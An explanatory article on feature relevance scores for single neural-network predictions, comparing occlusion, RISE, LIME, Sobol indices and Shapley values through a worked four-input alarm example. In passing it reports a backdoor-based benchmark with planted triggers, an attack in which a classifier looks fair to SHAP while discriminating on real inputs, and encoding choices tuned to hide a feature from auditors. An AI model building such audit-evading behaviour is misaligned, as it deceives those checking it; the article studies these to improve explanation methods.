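# Feature Relevance Scores for Single Predictions of Neural Network Classifiers

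## What a relevance score says about one prediction

A feature relevance score is a number that expresses how much one part of an input, such as a blood pressure reading, a pixel or a word, mattered to a classifier's output for that input. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores, many of them for neural networks, where an engineer can read every number in the calculation and still be unable to tell which parts of the input mattered. People often want these scores because they distrust a network's high accuracy, which can come from exploiting artifacts in its data. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) presents interpretation techniques as a way to check for this, especially in medicine and self-driving cars.

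### What a neural classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one class from a fixed set. A neural network does this with small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The results go to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. After that they stay fixed, and the network is a function from inputs to outputs.

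The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. For example, if two classes have logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit and, because softmax preserves the order, the highest probability.

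A scoring method takes a single input, called the instance, and a single output f, typically the logit of one class. It gives each feature of the instance a number for its contribution to f. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe these numbers as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. The scores apply only to that combination of network, instance and output, so a different image or class needs a new calculation.

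Even for a linear classifier f, which is a weighted sum of the features, it is not obvious what a feature's relevance score should be. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. Other methods multiply the weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average value. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) calls the weight "importance" and the product "influence". In its example of a student's average grade, a course's importance is its share of the credits, while its influence also depends on how the student's mark compares with the average of a reference group. If a course is worth a third of the credits and the student's mark equals the group's average, the course has an importance of one third and an influence of zero.

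### A network small enough to check by hand

Nonlinear networks add a harder problem, and four inputs are enough to produce it. Let x1, x2, x3 and x4 each lie between 0 and 1, and let

f = ReLU(x3) − ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2).

If x1 + x2 is at least x3, the second ReLU gives zero and f equals x3. Otherwise the x3 terms cancel and f equals x1 + x2. So f = min(x3, x1 + x2). The input x4 does not appear in the formula. The predicted class is "alarm" when f is at least 0.5 and "no alarm" otherwise.

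The four inputs are like readings from the parts of a fire alarm system. Two smoke detectors in the same room supply x1 and x2, a dial that arms the panel supplies x3, and a thermometer that isn't connected to the panel supplies x4. The dial is necessary, either detector can replace the other, and the thermometer has no effect.

The four-feature network combines two examples from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). In one, the output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches a ceiling. The other computes the minimum of two inputs. In the combined network, x3 is the ceiling.

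For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), the first ReLU outputs 1 and the second outputs ReLU(−1) = 0, so f = 1 and the class is alarm. Which of the four features mattered?

Few people would disagree about x3, since f drops to 0 when x3 does, or about x4. x1 is harder to judge. Because x2 is still 1, changing x1 to any value from 0 to 1 never brings the sum below x3, and f stays at exactly 1. This suggests that x1 did not matter, but the same test gives the same result for x2. Accepting both results means concluding that neither detector mattered, even though f is 0 and the alarm does not sound when x1 and x2 are both 0.

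Another method is to share the credit between the two detectors, x1 and x2. Both start at 0 and are switched on one at a time, while x3 stays at 1. The first one switched on raises f from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so x1 contributes one half on average over the two possible orders. If x2 had stayed at 0, x1 would have contributed the full 1.

Both verdicts on x1 are correct for the same function at the same instance, and differ only in their assumptions about x2. We could not choose between them by studying the network further, because the formula above is the whole network. The choice depends on which question the person asking wants answered.

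*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) reports the two kinds of effect separately. The method compares the instance with a background row, a second input that supplies replacement values. A feature's in-context effect is the change in output when its value in the instance is replaced by the background value. Its standalone effect is the change in output when only its value from the instance is put into the background row. With a background row of (0, 0, 1, 0), x1 has a standalone effect of 1 and an in-context effect of 0, and Oh's rules label it "redundant", meaning that the other features already supply what it would add. Changing only the background row, to all zeros, turns the dial off in that row, so x1 has no standalone effect either and its label changes to "inactive", the same as x4's.

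The ambiguity is common outside toy examples. Oh compared pairs of features with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used method that divides the output among the features, on eight real tabular datasets. Between 45 and 57 percent of the pairs received different labels, so two features with nearly the same score often worked in different ways.

"Did not matter" also has several meanings. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines irrelevance in statistical, predictive and causal terms, and also in terms of the function alone. The definitions based on the function alone vary in strictness. The strictest requires that f not depend on the feature anywhere, which holds for x4. A weaker one requires only that f not depend on the feature in some neighbourhood of the instance. This holds for x1 at (1, 1, 1, 1), where f equals x3 and small changes in x1 do not affect it.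 At (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), x1 fails both definitions, because f is 0.6 and any small change in x1 changes the output by the same amount. The weakest definition requires only that the derivative of f with respect to the feature be zero at the instance.

### Dataset importance, counterfactual examples and causes

Many measures of feature importance describe a whole dataset. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows. The result depends on which examples the dataset contains. Shuffling x1 would change nothing if x2 were 1 in every example, but it could change many outputs if x2 were always 0.

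Averages can also hide how a feature affects individual predictions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to separate one species of iris from two others and computed an explanation for each test flower. According to these explanations, flowers of the second species differed from the target species because their petals were smaller, and flowers of the third because their petals were larger. Petal size therefore had opposite effects in the two cases, and opposite effects can cancel in an average. Squaring the effects before averaging prevents this, but a feature with a strong effect on a few inputs and almost none on the rest still gets a low average, as *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

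A feature that is useful overall can also make a single prediction less accurate. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts cancer partly from whether a person carries a cigarette lighter. Carrying a lighter is associated with smoking, so the feature helps overall, but it wrongly raises the predicted risk for someone who carries one and does not smoke.

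*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves one connection between local and global statements: every feature is either necessary to the prediction for at least one input or redundant for all inputs. In the four-feature network, x4 is redundant for all inputs. x1 is not necessary at (1, 1, 1, 1) but is necessary at (1, 0, 1, 1), where the other detector is inactive.

A counterfactual example is an altered input that receives a different class. For the alarm, (1, 1, 0.4, 1) and (0.2, 0.2, 1, 1) are both counterfactual examples, each with f = 0.4. The second leaves x3 unchanged, although x3 is the only feature whose removal alone stops the alarm. It instead changes x1 and x2, which had no effect when removed one at a time. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) states that changing the features with high scores need not be necessary or sufficient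 for a different outcome, and that a counterfactual may leave the highest-scoring features alone. A person who wants to know how to get a loan approved next time therefore needs the altered input, which a list of scores may not contain.

A feature can affect a model's output without affecting the event being predicted. Turning x3 down causes f to fall, but even disconnecting both detectors from the panel has no effect on a fire. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the difference between the causal structure of a model and that of the phenomenon it models crucial but easily overlooked. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a weather model that has no record of today's weather but has the feature "wet ground". The feature helps to predict tomorrow's rain, but wetting the ground with a hose will not cause rain.

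Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, built small artificial systems with known causes and found errors in both directions when they read predictive scores causally. A feature that was an effect of the outcome scored high, though manipulating it would not have changed the outcome. In a chain where one feature acted on the outcome only through a second, the first scored low because the model could predict the outcome from the second alone, even though manipulating the first would have had a large effect.

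### The questions people bring to a score

At least five questions remain about a single prediction, and each has a definite answer for the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1). In the table, removing a feature means setting it to 0. The answers for x2 are the same as those for x1.

| Question | x1 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a small decrease do to f? | Nothing | Lowers f by the same amount | Nothing |
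| What does removal do to f? | Nothing | Lowers f from 1 to 0 | Nothing |
| What share of the credit for f does it get? | A part, equal to that of x2 | The largest part | None |
| Which of its values keep the alarm on, with the other inputs fixed? | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Can its value help to guarantee the alarm, whatever the remaining inputs are? | Yes, together with x3 | Yes, together with x1 or x2 | No |

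Scores based on small changes, removal or permitted values are the same for x1 and the unconnected thermometer, while scores based on credit sharing or guarantees differ between the two. Someone who wants to know whether a sensor is safe to disconnect today, with everything else working, has good reason to prefer the first group, in which x1 has no effect. But those scores are dangerous for someone deciding whether the building needs the sensor at all.

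The question about small changes takes the least computation to answer in a neural network, and people easily mistake it for a broader one. Montavon and colleagues observe that a score based on the slope of f shows what would make a picture more or less a car, when the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues more broadly that the meaning of many published scores is ambiguous, citing large gradients and high Shapley values as examples. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, which extends the two-detector calculation to any number of features.

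### How the methods developed

Work on neural networks began with sensitivity analysis, in which Zurada, Engelbrecht, Dimopoulos and others in the 1990s computed the derivative of a trained network's output with respect to each input. *NeuralSens* (2020) describes the method as evaluating these derivatives across the training data, and several researchers defended it as a way to find inputs that are irrelevant over the whole dataset. In the same decade Främling introduced contextual importance, which varies a feature of one instance over its range and records how far the output moves. Few researchers adopted it, and by Främling's own account the field seems to have forgotten it. In 2009 Baehrens and colleagues wrote that decision trees were the only existing method that could explain individual predictions, which suggests that they did not know of contextual importance. They proposed using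 the gradient of the class probability at the instance.

Work on image classifiers made the problem popular. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues computed the slope of a class's logit with respect to every pixel in one backward pass and displayed the result as a saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering parts of the image and observing how the classifier's output changed. According to Molnar and colleagues, interest in interpretable machine learning rose sharply from about 2015. LIME, introduced in 2016, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the instance. SHAP followed in 2017 and brought Shapley values into wide use.

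These methods return scores but do not guarantee what happens when several features change together. Starting in 2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche took a logical approach, as did Ignatiev and colleagues soon afterwards. They searched for the smallest sets of features whose values fix the predicted class, whatever the values of the other features. This approach is more rigorous, but according to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, it depends on complex automated reasoning software and its results can be hard for people to understand.

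Older approaches are still used alongside newer ones, and researchers often compare them as if they estimated the same quantity. Raskutti and colleagues advise against this unless the methods are known to share a definition of relevance. In the alarm example, a slope of 0 for x1 and a credit of one half are both correct because they measure different things. A benchmark that ranked one above the other would reflect which definition of relevance its designer chose.

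## Choosing the output, the features and the replacement values

Computing a score requires choosing the output to explain, the units that count as features, and the value that replaces an absent feature. Software usually has a default for each, so people often make these choices without noticing. Changing just one of these choices can turn a large score into zero.

### Logit, probability or margin

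The output to explain is usually the logit of a class, its probability, or the margin, which is the logit of the class minus the logit of a rival class. People read and act on probabilities, which is a good reason to explain them, but probabilities saturate. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. If removing a feature lowers m from 10 to 6, the probability falls by only 0.0024, from 0.99995 to 0.9975. The same drop in m from 2 to −2 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. When a prediction is very confident, every feature may therefore have a score near zero if the output is the probability, even features that change the margin a lot.

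Logits do not saturate in this way, but a single logit leaves out the other classes. Suppose the fire alarm network had two logits, f + x4 for "alarm" and 0.5 + x4 for "no alarm". Softmax depends only on the difference between them (the margin), so x4 cancels and has no effect on the probabilities. A score for the margin therefore gives x4 zero, but at (1, 1, 1, 1) setting x4 to 0 lowers the alarm logit from 2 to 1, as much as setting x3 to 0 does.

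Wang and Wang (*Why Not Other Classes?*, 2022) make the same argument for linear classifiers in general, and illustrate the problem with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. Their network gave the albatross a probability of 0.221 and a similar bird, the northern fulmar, 0.731. They scored the regions of the image with GradCAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, and then blurred the regions that counted against "albatross". This should have raised the albatross's probability, but when they used scores for the albatross logit, it fell below 0.05, because most of the bird was evidence for both species and stronger evidence for the fulmar. When they used contrastive scores, which subtract the scores for the rival classes, weighted according to each rival's probability, it rose to 0.835.

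Wang and Wang prove that, for gradients, explaining the probability gives the same scores as this weighted contrast, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. This factor is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. It shrinks all the scores for one image by the same proportion, so saturation doesn't change their ranking and mainly distorts comparisons between images.

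Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code. They took bird images for which the classifier had a strong second candidate class, kept only the regions that GradCAM scored as evidence for that class, and blurred the rest. The second class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with logit scores and to 0.759 with contrastive scores. Replacing the other regions with zeros or average colours instead of blurring them gave almost the same results. The heatmaps did not look like the originals, which Eriksson and colleagues attributed to undocumented differences in how the two teams drew them.

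A margin is measured against a chosen rival class, and the scores depend on that choice, because the features that separate a fulmar from an albatross may not separate it from a gull. A feature's score can also change sign. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes an image of a car and a locomotive in which the locomotive adds to the logit for "passenger car" but counts against that class when the explanation includes the rival classes.

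Other evidence favours logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that explaining logits helps methods locate the relevant part of an image, and that the gap between logit and probability scores shrinks as the number of classes grows. Wang and Wang expect more classes to make single-logit scores worse, because one logit then uses a smaller share of the last layer. The benchmark tests whether methods find a planted trigger, and the trigger may favour one class so strongly that the others hardly matter. The margin still seems the best choice for explaining why the network chose one class over another. The four-feature network has only one output, and f − 0.5 already acts as its margin.

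### Pixels, regions, tokens and encoded categories

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and changing one rarely affects the output because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Many methods therefore score superpixels, which are patches of similar colour and texture. This reduces computation and makes the result easier to read, but a patch that covers both an animal's ear and the grass behind it gets a single score. In text, the natural units for the network are tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, so a reader who wants one score per word may have to combine the scores of several tokens. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) scores concepts that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activity and measures their effect on the margin between two classes.

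Grouping also changes the scores of features outside the group. At (1, 1, 1, 1), with zeros as replacements, merging the two smoke detectors into one feature lowers the Shapley value of the dial x3 from 2/3 to 1/2. With separate detectors, x3 adds 1 to the output in every order where at least one detector comes before it, which is two thirds of the orders. With the detectors merged, x3 comes after them in only half of the orders.

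Categorical features raise a similar problem, because networks take only numbers as input. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature with one input per possible value, set to 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the rest. A non-smoker then has "smoker = yes" set to 0 and "smoker = no" set to 1, and an explanation may give a high score to both inputs or to only one. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, add up the scores of a feature's inputs to get one score for the feature.

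Hwang and colleagues measured how much ordinary encoding decisions can change SHAP scores. They used census data from Virginia for two tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 (46,144 people) and whether a person has public health insurance (25,524 people). The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so the sizes of the effects may differ for neural networks. In the first experiment, they grouped ages into ranges and trained a new model for each grouping. For some people, age moved by as much as 20 places in the feature ranking. Since the models also changed, the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from the explanation alone.

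The second experiment kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. For one person, replacing the exact age with the median of one of 12 equal ranges lowered the score of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. The team then used an optimiser to find the ranges that made age look least important. For at least 88 percent of people, the scores still added up to the class the model originally predicted, so an auditor who checked only that total would usually find nothing wrong. In the insurance task, merging White and Black people into one category brought the score of race close to zero.

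This works because changing a person's recorded age from 30 to 41 slightly changes the input, and SHAP explains the input it receives. An auditor would need the original encoding as well as the model.

### What stands in for an absent feature

Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature means giving it another value. In the four-feature network at (1, 1, 1, 1), replacing x3 with 0 lowers f by 1, while replacing it with 0.5 lowers f by 0.5. If the baseline for x3 is 1, its value in the instance, f doesn't change and x3 gets a score of zero, although the alarm can't sound without it. Likewise, in an image with a black baseline, a cat's black fur gets a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on it.

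Zero is the simplest baseline, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists several well-known methods that use it. But the meaning of zero depends on the encoding. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if male is encoded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that encodes male as 1. Using the mean as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but it compares the man with someone who is half male and half female, and it gives a score of 0 to any feature whose value is average.

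For images, blurring looks more natural than a black patch, but *Explaining by Removing* points out that it fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. A generative model can instead fill the gap with realistic content based on the rest of the picture, but it may put back what was removed. If most of a car is still visible, the model will probably fill in the missing wheel, and the wheel will then seem unimportant.

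Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. They tested an algorithm for finding such points on synthetic data. However, different neutral baselines can give different scores. In the fire alarm example, (1, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.25, 1, 1) are both on the boundary, with f = 0.5. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), the first baseline gives x3 all the credit, while the second gives x3 none and each detector 0.25.

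No baseline has proved best in general. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines on image classifiers and found that their effects depended on the network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats each baseline as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. That suggests choosing a baseline that represents the comparison the user cares about, such as a healthy patient or an approved applicant, and reporting it with the scores.

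### Marginal and conditional value functions

Instead of one baseline, a method can average over many. Let S be the set of known features, R the remaining ones, and x the instance. A value function v(S) specifies the output when only the features in S are known. There are three common versions:

- Single-reference: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where b is one fixed baseline.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where E is the average over values of R drawn from the data without regard to x_S.
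- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], where the average covers only cases that match the known values.

The marginal version averages the single-reference version over baselines drawn from the data. It equals the conditional version when the features are statistically independent, which they seldom are.

Suppose that in the fire alarm's data x1 and x2 are always 1, while x3 and x4 are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. On these data f equals x3. The table shows v for the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) and the resulting Shapley values, with (1, 1, 0, 0) as the single reference. The features x1 and x2 never differ from their replacements, so their Shapley values are zero in every row.

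| Value function | Neither x3 nor x4 known | Only x3 known | Only x4 known | Both known | Shapley value of x3 | Shapley value of x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives x4 half the credit even though the network ignores it. Anyone who knows that x4 is 1 can infer that x3 is 1 too, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Whichever of the two becomes known first gets the whole increase of 0.5, and each comes first in half the orders.

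Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a two-feature version of this example to argue for marginal values. They reason that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so a score should measure the effect of setting one input and leaving the others unchanged. The original SHAP paper defined its scores with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the scores should instead be defined with marginal averages. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an opposing argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

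Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. Marginal scores are "true to the model" because a feature that the model never uses gets zero, whereas conditional scores are "true to the data" because features that carry the same information share the credit. In one example, a linear model predicted deaths from health survey data without using body mass index, but the index still got a nonzero conditional score because it was correlated with features that the model did use. Such a score would mislead an engineer looking for a fault in the model, but it would be useful to a regulator who suspects that a lender's model has reconstructed a forbidden feature from permitted ones.

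The paper tests each side with an experiment. For loan applicants, setting the features with the highest marginal scores to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default much more than setting those with the highest conditional scores. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score is the change in output from setting the feature to its average. The other experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did from a model that tends to pick one gene out of each correlated group. But the team found that marginal scores also divided the credit among correlated genes when they used a model that spreads its weights over those genes. Someone studying the genes could therefore change the model instead of the value function.

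### Inputs that never occur in the data

Marginal and single-reference scores also combine values from different cases, which can produce unrealistic inputs. For example, a person's real weight may be combined with someone else's body mass index in a way that is physically impossible. A photograph with a grey square in it is similarly unrealistic for a network trained only on ordinary pictures. Training pushes the network towards correct outputs on realistic inputs but does little to constrain its behaviour on unrealistic ones.

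A small change to the fire alarm shows how this can affect a score. Let g = f + ReLU(x4 − x3). In the data described above, x3 and x4 are always equal, so the added term is zero and g gives the same output as f in every real case. But computing the marginal score of x4 also requires evaluating g at (1, 1, 0, 1), where f is 0 and g is 1. The marginal Shapley values of x3 and x4 are 0.5 and 0 for f, and 0.25 each for g. The values for g are correct because g responds to x4, although it does so only on inputs that never occur. The conditional Shapley values of x3 and x4 are 0.25 each for both networks.

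Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier attack on SHAP that exploits this gap, using a classifier that can discriminate on real inputs but looks fair on other inputs.

Conditional averages avoid impossible combinations of feature values, but they are hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that a dataset may contain almost nobody who is exactly 5.879 feet tall, and matching on several features leaves even fewer cases. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional scores are highly sensitive to such sparse data. One solution is to train a second model to predict the classifier's output from the known features alone, but eight features give 254 partial sets to cover, and training a separate network for each takes too long.

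Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that can make predictions for a new table immediately. It was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons, and in the rest it was nearly as accurate as the best method and took much less time. Methods that assume normally distributed data did better when the simulated data were normal and clearly worse when they were not. Olsen and Christensen could measure these errors because they knew the true distribution of the simulated data. Users usually don't know the true distribution of real data, so they can't directly check how accurate the conditional scores are.

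## Scores from replacing features

Anyone who can send inputs to a network and read its outputs can compute relevance scores by replacing features and recording how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* describes 26 such methods by three choices: how they remove features, which output they explain, and how they turn the recorded outputs into one score per feature. The procedures below differ mainly in how they compute the score. In the fire alarm example, the instance is (1, 1, 1, 1) and a removed feature takes the value 0, so f is 1 when the dial x3 and at least one of the detectors x1 and x2 are present, and 0 otherwise.

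### One feature at a time

The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on the instance and record the output f(x).
2. Replace feature i with its baseline value, leave the other features unchanged, and run the network again.
3. Subtract the new output from f(x) to get the score of feature i, and repeat for the next feature.

Replacing one feature at a time takes d + 1 network calls for d features. The image version, occlusion, slides a grey or black square across the picture and scores the area under it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions on a 224 by 224 image.

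Prediction difference analysis averages over several replacement values instead of using one baseline. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed it in 2008, and Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to image networks. The probability of class c without feature i is

p(c | x without xi) = Σ p(a | other features) × p(c | x with xi = a),

where the sum runs over the possible values a of the feature. The score is log2 of the odds of c for the full input minus log2 of the odds without the feature, where the odds are p/(1 − p). A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 scores 3.2, and a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 scores 3.3, so the score doesn't flatten out when the network is confident.

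Zintgraf and colleagues removed patches of 10 by 10 pixels, since removing a single pixel usually has little effect on a network's output. For each patch they drew 10 replacements that fitted the surrounding pixels, and they scored each pixel by averaging the scores of all the patches that contained it. A 224 by 224 image has 46,225 patch positions, so scoring it takes more than 460,000 network calls. One image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network. The maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with replacement patches from other photographs. But a pixel that can be predicted well from its neighbours gets a low score even if the network relies on it.

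On the alarm, replacing one feature at a time gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Both detectors score 0 because replacing one leaves the other on, so the output doesn't change. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face, where hiding one eye or the mouth may barely change the output but hiding both may change it a lot. The scores can also add up to more than the output. At (1, 0, 1, 1), with one detector off, x1 and x3 each score 1, although the output is only 1.

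### Random masks and linear fits

To notice features that cover for each other, a procedure has to remove several at once. RISE does this with random masks:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens parts of it, and record the network's probability for the class.
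4. Repeat for N masks, and give each pixel the score

S(pixel) = (sum over masks of output × mask value at the pixel) / (N × average mask value).

The score estimates the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks, and the smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges that could affect the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. In one example, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

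If each of the alarm's features is visible with probability one half, the RISE scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.375). The unconnected thermometer x4 scores 0.375 because that is the average output over all masks. An irrelevant feature therefore doesn't score zero, and only the differences between scores are informative. Subtracting 0.375 from each score gives (0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0), so RISE does assign positive relevance to the two detectors.

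The typical failure of RISE is noise. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with bright specks in the background, which they attribute partly to using only a small sample of the possible masks. Fel and colleagues measured this noise by comparing RISE maps with the map for the same image after 10,000 model calls, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.73 after 7,000 calls.

LIME also removes random groups of features, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

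1. Represent the instance by parts that a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels.
2. Switch random groups of parts off and run the network on each altered input z.
3. Give each altered input the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the instance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Select at most K parts, and find the linear function g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². The coefficients of g are the scores.

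The network runs once for each altered input. With 5,000 altered inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. In one test, they explained a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The highlighted words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

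The result depends on σ, a software setting that can determine whether the detectors appear to matter. If all 16 on-off combinations of the alarm's features have equal weight, the best linear fit gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0). If σ is so small that only the instance and single removals count, the fit gives (0, 0, 1, 0), the same as occlusion.

A linear function also can't represent the fact that one detector makes the other redundant. With equal weights, the fit accounts for only 73 percent of the variance in the alarm's output. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is highly nonlinear near the instance, and suggest reporting the quality of the fit alongside the scores.

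### Variance shares and optimised masks

Fel and colleagues divide up the variance that random masks cause in the output. Their method uses Sobol indices, which engineers developed to find the inputs that most affect a simulation. With M_i as the mask value of region i, the two main indices are

first-order index: S_i = Var(E[f | M_i]) / Var(f)

total index: T_i = E[Var(f | all mask values except M_i)] / Var(f).

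The first-order index measures what a region does by itself. The total index adds all its interactions with other regions. Estimating them takes four steps:

1. Draw two tables, A and B, each with N masks of d values between 0 and 1.
2. For each region i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B.
3. Run the network on the image under every mask in A, B and the d copies, which takes N(d + 2) calls.
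4. For the total index, average the squared differences between the outputs for A and for copy i, and divide by twice the variance.

With N = 32 and an 11 by 11 grid, this takes 3,936 calls, about half as many as RISE. The maps also settled faster. After 1,000 calls, the rank correlation with the 10,000-call map was 0.8, compared with 0.65 for RISE.

With masks that only switch features on or off, the alarm's first-order indices are (1/15, 1/15, 9/15, 0) and its total indices are (4/15, 4/15, 12/15, 0). The total index of x1 is four times its first-order index, so most of x1's influence depends on the other features. A user can see such interactions by comparing the two indices, but not from a single score per feature.

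These indices have no sign, so they don't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from occlusion. This variant would lose the indices' advantage in the alarm example. Occluding either detector alone doesn't change the output, so both signs are zero, and multiplying by them would give both detectors a score of zero.

Optimised masks replace random sampling with a search. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) is an early example. In its simplest form, the search minimises

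f(masked input) + λ × (area removed),

where λ sets the price of removing more. The search starts from some mask, computes how the total would change with each mask value, adjusts the mask and repeats. Each adjustment takes a forward and a backward pass, so for practical purposes this method needs the network's gradients as well as its outputs. In the timings of Fel and colleagues, a later version took 26 seconds per image, compared with 13 for RISE and 6 for Sobol indices.

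In the alarm example, the search removes only x3, because that makes f 0 and removing a detector as well would only increase the quantity being minimised. A search for the smallest set of features that keeps the alarm on has two equally good answers, x3 with x1 and x3 with x2. If an optimiser returns only one of these sets, the other detector looks irrelevant.

### Shapley values as averages over orders

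Shapley values remove the arbitrary choice between the detectors by averaging each feature's credit over all orders in which features can be added. In any order, the credits sum to the total change, f(x) − f(baseline), because each step begins where the previous one ended.

The table shows the alarm's six orders without x4, which never changes the output.

| Order | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 | Credit of x3 |
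|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The Shapley values are therefore (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0), which sum to 1. In the earlier two-detector calculation, x1 got 1/2 because the dial was on from the start. Here the dial starts at 0, so x1 gets credit only if it comes after the dial and before the other detector.

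Many orders lead to the same calculation, since a feature's credit depends only on which features came before it. Let S be that set and v(S) the output when only S is known. Grouping the orders by S gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

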